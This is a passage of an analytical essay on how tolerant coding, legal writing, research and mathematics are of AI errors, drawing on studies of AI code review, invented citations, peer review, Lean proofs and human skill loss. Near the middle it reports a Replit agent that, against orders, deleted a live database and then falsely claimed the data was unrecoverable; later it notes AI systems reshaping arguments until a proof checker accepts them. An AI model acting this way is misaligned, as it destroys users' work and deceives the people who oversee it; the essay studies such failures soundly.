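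These figures don't measure how often ordinary AI-written code is insecure, because the researchers chose tasks that invite a security mistake. Wu and colleagues mostly started from code in which human programmers had already made that mistake. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, looked at real changes on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found suspicious patterns such as exposed passwords in 2.9 percent of AI agents' changes and 4.6 percent of people's. A search for patterns can't confirm that a flaw is exploitable, and the changes date from late 2024 to mid-2025. Still, Kraishan's results give no sign that agents wrote less secure code than the people working beside them.

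### Code review by people and by AI

In code review, someone other than the author reads the change before it is merged. The reviewer can ask whether the code does what its users need and what an attacker could do with it, and can object to a design that works today but will be hard to maintain. The main drawback is the time it takes the reviewer.

People miss a lot. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites an older study of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, in which 54 percent of reviews failed to spot bugs in changes that the reviewers approved.

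AI reviewers have improved quickly. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects, each with a later confirmed bug. Human reviewers had found half of the bugs before the merge, and people found the rest only afterwards. The AI reviewers weren't told that there was a bug, and a review counted as a success if the bug was among its five most serious findings. Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9 percent of the bugs, at $2.97 and about ten minutes per review. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, caught 47.7 percent.

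Claude Opus 5 found 79.6 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2 percent of those they had missed. Its lower rate on the missed bugs shows that human and AI reviewers share some weaknesses. People had caught half the bugs in the sample, so people and AI together would have caught 82.1 percent. The researchers chose that even split, though they also found the two kinds of bug about equally common. The sample excludes bugs that nobody ever found, so the true catch rates are probably lower.

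AI reviewers do best when the bug is visible in the changed lines. The insurer's security flaw might be visible there if the new code clearly writes files to whatever path the archive specifies. AI reviewers do worse on large changes and on bugs that depend on the rest of the system. When Yang and colleagues repeated the test on one large company's private code, where such bugs are more common, performance fell by up to 25.5 percent.

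Shen and colleagues made their test harder in another way, by using 55 AI-written changes that were wrong but had passed the benchmark's tests. They asked three Claude models to accept or reject each change. Every model accepted at least 45 percent of them, even at the highest of the three effort settings tried. The reviews were cheap, at about nine cents each for the largest model, and false alarms were fairly rare, with 27 rejections in 315 reviews of correct changes. The study's main weakness is its definition of "wrong", because for 32 of the 55 changes the original problem description may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked.

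Older models did even worse. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found in *CR-Bench-v2* that the best of their systems, built on GPT-5 models, caught about a third of known bugs. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, caught only 8.1 percent, although 78 percent of its comments were useful. A team that judged the tool by how helpful its comments seemed would badly overestimate how many bugs it catches.

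A bug may also be found but not fixed. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations and found that programmers adopted 16.6 percent of AI reviewers' suggestions and 56.5 percent of human reviewers'. Many of the ignored AI suggestions were probably trivial or wrong, but a programmer who gets used to ignoring them may ignore an important one too.

The table applies the break-even formula to these catch rates, using the invented coding task from earlier, in which automation saves $80 of labour, a repair costs $40 and a missed error costs $2,000. A human review costs $20, and the AI reviews cost what the researchers paid.

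| Review | Catch rate | Cost of review | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed in the original example | 90% | $20 | 0.25 |
| People and Claude Opus 5, Yang and colleagues | 82.1% | $23 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 5 alone, Yang and colleagues | 71.9% | $3 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Shen and colleagues | 55% | $0.09 | 0.09 |
| No review | 0% | $0 | 0.04 |

Review catches a smaller share of errors than in the original example. At the measured rates, the tool can get about one task in seven wrong, down from one in four. That is still a high tolerance compared with driving, and a better AI reviewer now raises it at little cost. The size of the loss from a missed error matters more than any of these differences between reviewers.

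### Whether reviewers keep up

A catch rate applies only to code that somebody reviews, and agents write a lot of code. According to *PRECEPT* (2026), the share of proposed changes on GitHub that were first drafted by an agent rose from 17 percent in March 2026 to more than 40 percent in September.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged changes per engineer. By April 2026 the company had roughly met that goal, and AI had written about 90 percent of the changes. Compared with early 2025, the volume of changes grew 3.1 times while the number of human reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that a person commented on fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19 to 84 percent.

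The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and the researchers found no jump in bug fixes soon after AI-written changes, although we might expect more bugs to get through. The large increase in the number of changes reviewed by AI may explain this. If a human review catches half of the errors, an AI review catches a third, and they miss errors independently, the company's overall catch rate would have risen slightly, from about 48 to 52 percent. If the AI review catches 72 percent, the overall rate would have risen from 52 to 74 percent.

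The total number of missed errors can still grow. If the catch rate rises from 48 to 52 percent while the volume triples, nearly three times as many errors reach users. He and colleagues warn that reversals and quick fixes are crude measures that miss outages, slow-growing defects and code that nobody in the company understands any more.

Open-source projects review even less. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61 percent of 33,596 AI-written changes on GitHub got no review, and that AI alone reviewed most of the others. In projects with both AI and human authors, AI-written changes went unreviewed less often than human-written ones (29 percent compared with 35 percent), and a person took part in reviewing about 30 percent of each. However, about a quarter of people's comments on the AI-written changes were instructions to an agent,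 such as to fix a failed test, so these figures may overstate how closely people reviewed the AI's work.

### Release, monitoring and reversal

A company can release a change to a small share of its users, such as 1 percent, and wait before extending it. This delays the feature, but it limits the harm from any error and runs the code on real inputs that nobody put in a test. Such a trial is best at catching frequent, obvious errors. If customers upload 1,000 archives during the trial, there is only about a 10 percent chance that even one loses a document. With 50,000 archives the chance is above 99 percent, but somebody still has to notice that a document is missing. The trial can also miss the attack flaw, which has no effect until an attacker finds it.

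The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 shows what can happen without this stage. CrowdStrike, whose security software runs deep inside Windows, sent a faulty update to customers worldwide at once. The update relied on a 21st input value when the software supplied only 20, and a bug in CrowdStrike's checking program let it through. Computers crashed within minutes. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then the update had disabled about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. Withdrawing it didn't repair those machines, and technicians had to fix many of them by hand because they could no longer start properly. CrowdStrike later began releasing such updates in stages.

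Monitoring continues after the full release. Programs count crashes, slow responses and failed payments, and alert an engineer when the numbers look wrong. The main burdens are equipment, false alarms and staff on call at night. Monitoring would have caught the upload feature's crash quickly if the tests had missed it, but it is much less likely to catch errors when the system still seems to work normally. In 2017 attackers used a known flaw to enter the systems of Equifax, a US credit-reporting company, and went unnoticed for about two and a half months. They took the personal data of about 147 million people, including most of their Social Security numbers.

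If monitoring or a customer's complaint reveals an error, programmers can reverse the change, often in minutes. Kraishan found signs of a reversal within 90 days for 11.5 percent of merged changes by people, 6.1 percent of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5 percent of those by Devin, another coding agent. These rates are rough because Kraishan searched for reversal messages in the later history of each change's most-edited file, and some of those reversals may have undone a different change. People also reverse changes that contain no error.

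Reversing a change restores the old code but may not undo the change's effects. The insurer could remove the upload feature in minutes, but it could recover the lost documents only if it had kept the original archives, and it could not take back stolen data.

### Karpathy's reply

In his interview with Patel, Karpathy said that failures in production code, which real users depend on, can do serious harm, as they can in driving. He made an exception for much "vibe coding", in which people let an AI write a program and barely look at the code. In production code, he said, any mistake can open a security hole and leak the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. A car accident can injure someone or do worse, but he called the possible harm from software "almost unbounded". When Patel imagined an agent that broke some important system once every seven years, Karpathy answered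 that this would be very easy to do. He added that software might be the harder problem in some ways, because software engineering covers far more ground than driving, which is one task among thousands.

He is right about the size of the worst losses. No single car crash could do as much damage as the CrowdStrike update. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated that the outage directly cost the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. But the formula depends on the average loss per error, and very large losses are rare. The National Safety Council estimates that US road crashes cost $559 billion in 2024, or $5.4 billion about every three and a half days. The crashes also killed about 100 people a day. Although the two estimates don't cover the same things, driving does more harm through many small accidents than software did in one of its worst outages.

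Driving is intolerant of errors both because the possible loss is large and because the harm may come before anyone can step in. Whether the second reason also applies to software depends on how people use it.

Throwaway code has neither part. If an analyst asks for a script to draw one chart and it fails, she asks again. A chart that is wrong but looks right can mislead her, but the code itself harms no one. Karpathy also makes an exception for throwaway code. The exception stops applying when somebody puts the program online and customers start entering their details.

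Mistakes in reviewed production code can cause enormous losses, but there is usually time to prevent them. Programmers who are worried about a change can test it for a week. Even in the Equifax breach, a fix for the flaw had been public for about two months when the attackers got in. Equifax failed to use that time, which is a reason to worry about how carefully people will check AI-written code, but it had far longer to act than a driver whose car is about to hit a pedestrian. In production code, Karpathy's argument is strongest for security flaws, because tests, staged releases and monitoring are all weak against them and the harm is permanent.

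An agent that acts directly on a live system comes closest to driving. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit and had told it to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then generated a false message that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it. Nothing checked the command before it took effect, so the loss was small only because the deletion could be reversed. In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during security tests.

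If an agent with direct access saves $80 per hour of work, nothing checks its commands and a serious mistake costs $100,000, the break-even error rate is 0.0008 per hour. The rate in the invented driving example was 0.0003 per hour. When code was reviewed and a mistake caused only a small loss, the break-even rate for coding was 850 times the rate for driving. With direct access it is less than three times as high, and the remaining difference comes only from the higher value of a programmer's hour.

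Engineers can usually avoid this situation, though. They can give the agent a copy of the database, keep backups that it can't delete, or require approval before any command that destroys data. After the Lemkin incident, Replit began separating customers' test databases from their live ones. Each safeguard slows the agent down or limits what it can do, and a company in a hurry may skip it. But the designers of a coding agent can allow time to catch an error before it does harm, while for a car moving at 30 miles an hour, the traffic and the road determine how much time there is. Karpathy's reply therefore narrows the objection about error tolerance without defeating it. The objection holds for most programming, is weaker for security, and nearly fails for agents that can take irreversible actions on their own.

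### Many agents at once

Patel then pointed out that an agent writes code constantly, so even if it made only one catastrophic mistake in the amount of code a person writes in seven years, the mistake would come much sooner. An agent that writes ten times as fast as a person would produce that much code in about eight months. A single robot driver can't speed up like this, because traffic and speed limits hold it to roughly a human pace.

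Running many copies has the same effect, for cars as well as coding agents. The human drivers in the IIHS study crashed about once every 8,200 hours. If a coding agent made catastrophic errors at that rate, 10,000 agents working in parallel would make one about every 49 minutes, and a fleet of 10,000 cars would crash equally often. American drivers together already have a police-reported crash about every five seconds.

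Catastrophic errors become more frequent as agents are added, but the useful work grows at the same pace. With 10,000 agents, an error occurs every 49 minutes, and in that time the agents do 8,200 hours of work, worth $656,000 at $80 an hour. If the average catastrophic error costs less than that, the agents are worth using, whether there are ten of them or 10,000. More agents do require more people to clean up after errors, and would probably reduce the public's patience, since newspapers report accidents rather than accidents per hour worked.

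This arithmetic assumes that the agents fail independently, but copies of one model may not. At the opposite extreme, every failure would hit all 10,000 copies at once. The average would still be 10,000 failures per 8,200 hours, but they would all happen together about once every 342 days of continuous work, with no failures on 99.7 percent of days.

Shared failures are therefore hard to anticipate. In six months of continuous work, 10,000 independent agents would produce about 5,300 catastrophic errors, enough to warn their owners. If the agents always failed together, they would have a 59 percent chance of getting through the same six months without one, and their owners could easily conclude that they were safe. When the failure came, it would also do more damage than 10,000 separate failures, because no working copies would be left to take over.

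Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. If the six agents tested by Wu and colleagues had failed independently, we would expect all six to fail on about 24 percent of the tasks. They all failed on 56 percent, even though they came from six companies whose different methods and data might have been expected to make their failures more varied. Copies of a single model should overlap even more. Some tasks are hard for every agent, which explains part of the overlap. Agents can also spread an error by imitation. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that agents given the same task wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure, and that prompting reduced this effect but didn't remove it.

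Cars that run the same program share its errors, but each car usually meets the situation that triggers an error at a different time and place. A strange roadworks layout may cause errors in only the few cars that pass it, as it did near Burlingame, while the rest of the fleet drives normally. Many cars can have trouble at once when something affects a whole city. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars reached dark traffic lights and requested confirmation from remote staff at about the same time. The requests piled up, and stopped cars added to the congestion. Software is more exposed to simultaneous failures, because an attacker who finds a flaw in a widely used program can trigger it everywhere in one afternoon.

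A large advantage of sharing a program is that one correction can repair every copy, whereas a human driver who learns from a crash doesn't make other drivers better. But a bad update can also reach every copy, as happened to CrowdStrike's customers, so the company that runs the fleet also has to release its corrections in stages.

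## Which mistakes in writing and research are caught

Programmers can run a program to see whether it works, but someone has to read a legal brief and compare it with its sources, which may take longer than drafting it with AI. Peer reviewers usually give research papers a closer reading, and a computer can now check every step of a mathematical proof.

### Invented citations and facts

Courts provide the best evidence, because judges issue public decisions that describe the errors they find. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recounts the best-known case, in which a Manhattan judge penalised two lawyers in 2023 for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue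 Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) put the count at 712 in late December 2025, with about 90 percent of the decisions from that year. By 12 October 2026 the count had reached 2,184, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, an increase of about five decisions a day.

Many of these people had no lawyer. Vaquill counted 885 US entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) is a barrister's list of British cases, including suspected and disputed ones. People without a lawyer make up 64 percent of its entries and lawyers 18 percent.

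These counts include only the errors that somebody noticed, so we can't calculate a catch rate from them, but they do show who notices. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) explains that when the person filing a document doesn't check it, opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges have to. Opposing lawyers have a strong motive to look, but it takes them time. A New York judge ordered one lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Finding the errors can also be slow. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal court in Delaware fined two lawyers $3,000 for invented authorities in a brief from the year before.

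Sometimes the error gets past the judge too. In May 2026 the supreme court of the US state of Georgia threw out a trial court's order. Charlotin lists the case as involving invented citations by both the prosecutor and the judge. In April a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that did not exist. Higher courts corrected both errors, but only after the judge and the arbitrator, who were supposed to check the citations, had made or accepted them.

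The penalties are mostly small. Vaquill found a payment of more than $1 in 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, and the median of those payments was $3,000. A lawyer who saves $1,500 of work on each brief could pay $3,000 on every second brief and break even, leaving aside lost clients and damage to reputation. Opponents, the court and the client bear much of the remaining loss.

Newer models still produce false legal citations. Liu and colleagues gave eight versions of ChatGPT's free default model the same 92 legal drafting prompts and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25 percent of the citations were false in the earliest models and 1.23 percent in the best model of mid-2024, but the rate rose to 6.57 percent in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. If false citations occur independently, a brief with 20 citations has a 22 percent chance of containing at least one at the lowest rate and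 a 74 percent chance at GPT-5.1's rate. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and the cases were less famous, so they take longer to check.

AI can do some of this checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked AI agents with access to legal databases to find them. GPT-5 caught 84.4 percent, but about six in ten of the passages it flagged contained no error. Anthropic's Claude Code agent, running Opus 4.8, caught 62.8 percent and raised far fewer false alarms. False alarms would be a larger share of the flags in real filings, where fewer citations are wrong. The free databases the agents used also omit some cases and many page numbers, and GPT-5 caught only 53 percent of wrong page references.

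Consultants' reports have no opposing side with a reason to check them. In July 2025 the Australian government published a 237-page welfare report that it had paid the consulting firm Deloitte $290,000 to write. Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, noticed citations of nonexistent academic papers and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version in October and agreed to a partial refund (Fortune, 2025). In November Fortune (2025) reported fabricated research in a second Deloitte report, which had cost a Canadian government more than a million dollars.

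Deloitte wrote that its corrections to the Australian report did not affect the findings or recommendations. If so, the false references had not been supporting the findings. Apparently nobody at the firm or in the department had looked up the references before the report came out, and Rudge might also have missed a less obvious error in the analysis.

Readers and sources often check journalism after it is published. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list on which 10 of the 15 books did not exist, and readers noticed within days. In February 2026 the technology site *Ars Technica* retracted an article containing quotations that an AI tool had made up, after the man it quoted pointed out that he had never said them. These errors were caught because readers could look up the books and the man knew his own words. An invented statistic about a distant country might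 not reach any reader who could tell it was false.

### What peer reviewers find

Journals and conferences ask other researchers to review a paper before publishing it. These reviewers know the subject, but they usually work unpaid for a few hours, without access to the original records.

The best measurements of how many errors peer reviewers catch come from old studies in medicine. Schroter and colleagues (2008), in *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?*, sent test papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. They planted nine major errors in each paper, such as a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors, or 29 percent, in the first paper and 3.0 in the third, and training made little difference. Godlee and colleagues (1998) planted eight weaknesses in a paper,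 and *BMJ* reviewers found an average of about two.

These figures may understate what reviewers can do, because someone who finds one fatal flaw may recommend rejection and stop looking. Journals also use several reviewers, and three who each caught 29 percent of the errors independently would together catch 64 percent. In practice they probably catch fewer, because some errors are easier for everyone to see. A single reviewer is still a weak check. With the costs assumed in the earlier coding example, a $20 review that caught 29 percent of errors would barely raise the break-even error rate.

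Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, report that submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose by 59.8 percent between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled because the conference began requiring authors to review. But the number of area chairs, the senior researchers who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, grew by only 31.9 percent, so the average number of submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1. Machine learning was already growing quickly, and these records don't show how much of the increase in submissions came from AI-assisted writing.

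There is more direct evidence that reviewers miss AI errors. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, in 2025. It found 100 invented citations in 51 of them, although several reviewers had read each paper. A false reference doesn't necessarily make a paper's result wrong, but it shows that the reviewers hadn't looked it up. Pangram, another detection company, estimated that AI also wrote about 21 percent of the reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference. Those reviews may miss the same errors as any AI that helped write the papers.

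A longer queue also changes which errors are worth catching. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) models an organisation that can either accept an AI system's answer or send it to a limited team of experts. It proves that as the experts' backlog grows, the optimal policy is to send them fewer cases and accept more errors. The model is not based on data, but an editor with too many submissions faces the same choice.

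### What a machine-checked proof leaves to people

Mathematics has the strongest check. Mathematicians can write definitions, a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small program called the kernel then accepts each step only if it follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the axioms or earlier results, so the check does not depend on a reviewer's attention or the author's reputation. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, and Lean's developers fixed one such bug in 2026, but these bugs are rare.

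In October 2026 the company Axiom Math used Lean to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of every finite system of symmetries. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which translated the proof into about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

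The work exposed errors in published arguments that had passed peer review and been used for decades. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but Axiom also had to resolve 34 "noteworthy deviations from the published record". The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that a published argument for the theorem had a problem, which they avoided by taking another route. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true although the proof was wrong.

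People reviewed those articles far more carefully than they review most consultants' reports, but errors remained. None of the errors overturned the theorem. Mathematicians often believe a result for several reasons, and a mistake in one argument may not make the conclusion false.

After the kernel has checked a proof, people still have to check that the statement proved is the one they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Someone who writes this for "natural numbers" in Lean has made a mistake, because those include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is false, so Lean will accept no proof of it, and the writer will soon notice. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous.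 If the writer accidentally covered only exponents divisible by four, Lean would accept a correct proof, but only of a result that Fermat himself could prove.

Checking the statement of Axiom's theorem means reading about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult definitions, and considers the proof itself the best evidence that they are right. This is reasonable for a definition that accidentally left a group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and could not be proved. But the theorem could still be proved if a definition let in something extra, so someone has to read the definitions to rule that out.

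Readers may also assume that a paper's Lean code proves its main result when it does not. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers and supplied Lean code for some of them. For about 38 of 290 theorems with code, the code neither states nor proves the paper's main result, and OpenAI never said that it did. Three papers without Lean code have been retracted because of a sign error that Lean's kernel would have caught.

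A checked theorem also doesn't guarantee that the written argument beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written proof. An AI system translating an argument into Lean can keep changing the argument until Lean's kernel accepts it. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, found a milder mismatch in Anthropic's proof of that theorem. The final statement is the standard one, but some intermediate results differ from those in the papers they come from. These differences matter mainly to someone who wants to reuse a step rather than just the final theorem.

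Lean, a proof checker, can check very little knowledge work. It can establish that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that a laboratory measured what it says it measured or that a court case exists.

### Why people get worse at checking as AI improves

Outside mathematics, people remain the main check on plausible errors. Their job gets harder as AI systems improve, because the remaining errors look more like correct work and people get less practice at finding them.

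Legal research shows the first change. Anyone with a database can discover that a case does not exist, so software companies built tools that look up real cases before answering. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which such tools still gave false or unsupported information 17 to 33 percent of the time. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender described answers that sounded reasonable and cited real cases but misstated what was in them. A lawyer has to read the case to find that kind of error.

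Even a warning may not be enough to get a mistake corrected. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa (2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing were not real. He removed the quotation marks but left the false account of the cases in place. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees in using AI. The court fined him $2,500.

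This gets worse when errors are rare, as it does for the owners of supervised self-driving cars. A reviewer who reads 20 answers a day encounters about five errors a day if the tool gets one in four wrong, but only about one every ten weeks if it gets one in a thousand wrong.

Gan and Gan use a model to examine the loss of practice. In it, an organisation can detect errors using basic evidence that anyone can see, its staff's skill and an automated checker. Skill fades unless staff practise, and practice costs money. When the checker improves, the same skill prevents fewer additional errors, so the organisation pays to maintain less skill. The table shows their example, which comes from a simulation, not from measurements of a real organisation.

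| Automated checker | Skill that staff keep | Errors caught with the checker | Errors caught when the checker first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The model adds three kinds of evidence. Basic evidence counts for 0.25, and a checker counts for 2.25, 6.25 or 16, depending on its strength. The square root of the total measures how well errors stand out from correct work. It determines the catch rate for a given acceptable rate of false alarms, here 5 percent. With the strong checker, the total is 16.73 and its square root is 4.09, so staff catch 99.3 percent of errors. Without a checker, the total is 0.73 and its square root is 0.85, so they catch 21.5 percent.

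Over a long period that includes checker failures, the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weak checker. While their checkers are down, however, the first misses 41.3 percent and the second 23.0 percent. The strong checker is the better choice if errors are equally likely and equally serious at all times, but the worse choice if serious errors cluster when the checker fails, for example because neither the AI system nor its checker can handle a new kind of work.

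The organisation can also protect itself by keeping enough skill to catch at least half of all errors during any failure of the checker, which would add about 15 percent to its costs in the simulation. It could instead accept more false alarms while the checker is down. Raising the false-alarm limit from 5 to 20 percent would lift its catch rate from 21.5 to 50.6 percent. Both remedies require someone to know that the checker has failed. Retraining afterwards is too slow to protect the work that arrives first.

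Evidence that people actually lose skill is weaker. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors at several medical centres found precancerous growths 28.4 percent of the time before the centres introduced AI assistance and 22.4 percent afterwards. This comparison was observational, so the patients or the doctors' effort may also have changed. Airline pilots who rely on automation retain their ability to handle the controls better than they retain the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Nuclear regulators require reactor operators to work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep an active licence, but there is no similar rule for editors or peer reviewers.

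### Sending only the doubtful answers to experts

If people can't check everything well, an organisation can let AI handle the easy cases and save its experts for the rest. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) tested this on questions about companies' financial reports. A small model, GPT-5.4-mini, wrote an answer, and a stronger one, GPT-6-luna, scored it from 0 to 1 and commented on it. If the score reached a threshold, the system released the answer. Otherwise the small model revised it, up to ten times, and a question that never passed went to an expert. In place of experts' judgements, Cho and Sun used the benchmark's answers, which they corrected.

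The table shows the results on 1,476 hard questions.

| Score needed | Rounds allowed | Share answered by AI | Errors among released answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 31.7% | 13.5% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 62.9% | 14.4% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 29.4% | 12.2% |
| 1.00 | 1 | 2.2% | 6.3% |
| 1.00 | 10 | 18.3% | 1.5% |

With a required score of 0.90, allowing a second round almost doubled the share of questions that AI answered and raised the error rate by only about one percentage point. From these figures, we calculate that about 15.4 percent of the answers added in the second round were wrong. Later rounds were worse, bringing the error rate to 24.7 percent across all answers that passed only after revision. Revision gave the small model more chances both to improve an answer and to get a wrong one past the checker.

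Requiring a perfect score worked much better. With ten rounds allowed, that rule released about 270 answers, of which four were wrong. An organisation with a 5 percent error limit could accept that rate, but would have trouble confirming it in advance. In 30 repeated trials with up to 800 expert evaluations each, Cho and Sun's method never approved any rule at the 5 percent limit. The method requires strong evidence because it compares many rules at once. Even a rule that made no errors would need about 88 correct answers in a row to pass. The perfect-score rule released fewer than one answer in five, so only a small share of the 800 evaluations were of answers it had released. At a 10 percent limit, the method approved the perfect-score rule in 22 of the 30 trials.

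Waymo has a similar difficulty with road deaths, since a safe record has to be long before it proves much. The financial questions are easier in one respect, because an organisation can collect evaluations before it releases anything, without anyone getting hurt. With 5,000 evaluations, AI could answer 24 percent of the full set of 8,495 questions, which includes easier ones, with an error rate of 1.2 percent. If evaluating an answer takes as long as producing one by hand, the organisation recovers the time spent on evaluations after about 20,000 questions. A large bank might reach that number quickly, but a small firm might never reach it. A better model would need fewer evaluations, but changing the model means starting them again.

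### Errors that nobody traces

All these checks happen before or soon after publication. An error that gets past them can last for years in research, and other people may build on it. If a paper depends on ten earlier findings and each has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 18 percent.

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economies shrank slightly, on average, when public debt exceeded 90 percent of national income. Politicians in several countries cited the finding to support spending cuts. Three years later Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, obtained the spreadsheet and found that a formula had left out five countries. When he and two colleagues corrected the formula and changed some disputed choices about the data, average growth was 2.2 percent instead of −0.1 percent, though the formula explained only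 a small part of the difference. If the paper did persuade a government to cut too much, people who lost their jobs as a result had no way of tracing the loss to the spreadsheet.

A car crash has an identifiable time, place and victim, so it costs the company money and newspapers report it. A wrong finding may lead doctors to stop using a drug, or a student to spend two years studying an effect that doesn't exist. The people harmed don't know there was an error, and the author may continue to collect citations. Some errors turn out to be harmless, as in the Unbalanced Group Theorem, but nobody knew that error was harmless until someone found and repaired it.

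The claim that knowledge work tolerates mistakes therefore combines two different situations. A reviewed program with a spare copy of its data tolerates mistakes because people can easily find and undo them. Much writing and research tolerates them because most of the harm doesn't reach the person who decides to use AI. Suppose a missed error in the earlier coding example cost the user $2,000 and other people $18,000. The user would still accept errors in up to one task in four, but the tool would save money overall only if errors occurred in fewer than about 3 percent of tasks.

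The objection about error tolerance still explains the timing of adoption. A company adopts a tool based on the harm it notices, so AI could spread through writing and research much faster than through driving even if its mistakes did comparable harm. Rapid adoption is therefore poor evidence that review is catching the mistakes. The tolerance is also less secure than it looks, because it can shrink without any change in the technology if courts, clients or journals start penalizing the people who let the errors through.

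## How tolerated mistakes speed up learning and use

The break-even error rate shows how good a system must be before it is worth using. Error tolerance can also affect how quickly the system gets that good. If mistakes do little harm, developers can let a system make thousands of them and train it on the results, and customers may pay for it while it still fails often.

As a system improves, it fails less often, so a developer needs more attempts to see the same number of failures. Seeing 100 failures takes about 1,000 attempts at 90 percent success, 10,000 at 99 percent and 100,000 at 99.9 percent. Someone has to pay for those attempts and tolerate the failures.

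### Dishes and cars

In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (September 2025), Patel asked Sergey Levine why household robots wouldn't take as long to arrive as self-driving cars. Levine researches robotics at UC Berkeley and co-founded Physical Intelligence, which builds AI models to control robots.

Levine's first point was that 2025 was a better year to start on robotics than 2009 was to start on self-driving. When Google started its self-driving project in 2009, engineers could tune a car's perception well enough for a good demo, but making it work in new surroundings was very hard. By 2025, they had methods that generalized much better. Levine did not claim that robotics was easier than driving, and he considers handling objects much harder in some ways.

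He then compared how people learn to drive with how they learn to wash dishes. No sensible parent would leave a teenager alone in a car to learn to drive, but many would let a child wash dishes unsupervised, even though dishes can break. A dishwashing robot can likewise be left to make mistakes. If it leaves food on a plate, it can wash the plate again and learn from the correction. Levine said a car can rarely make a mistake, correct it and learn from it, because the mistake itself has serious consequences.

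A company can therefore release a robot early to do a narrow job, use what it learns there to improve the robot, and then give it a wider job. Levine calls this process a flywheel, and he cares more about when it starts than about when household robots will be finished. His median estimate for a robot that can run a house by itself was five years.

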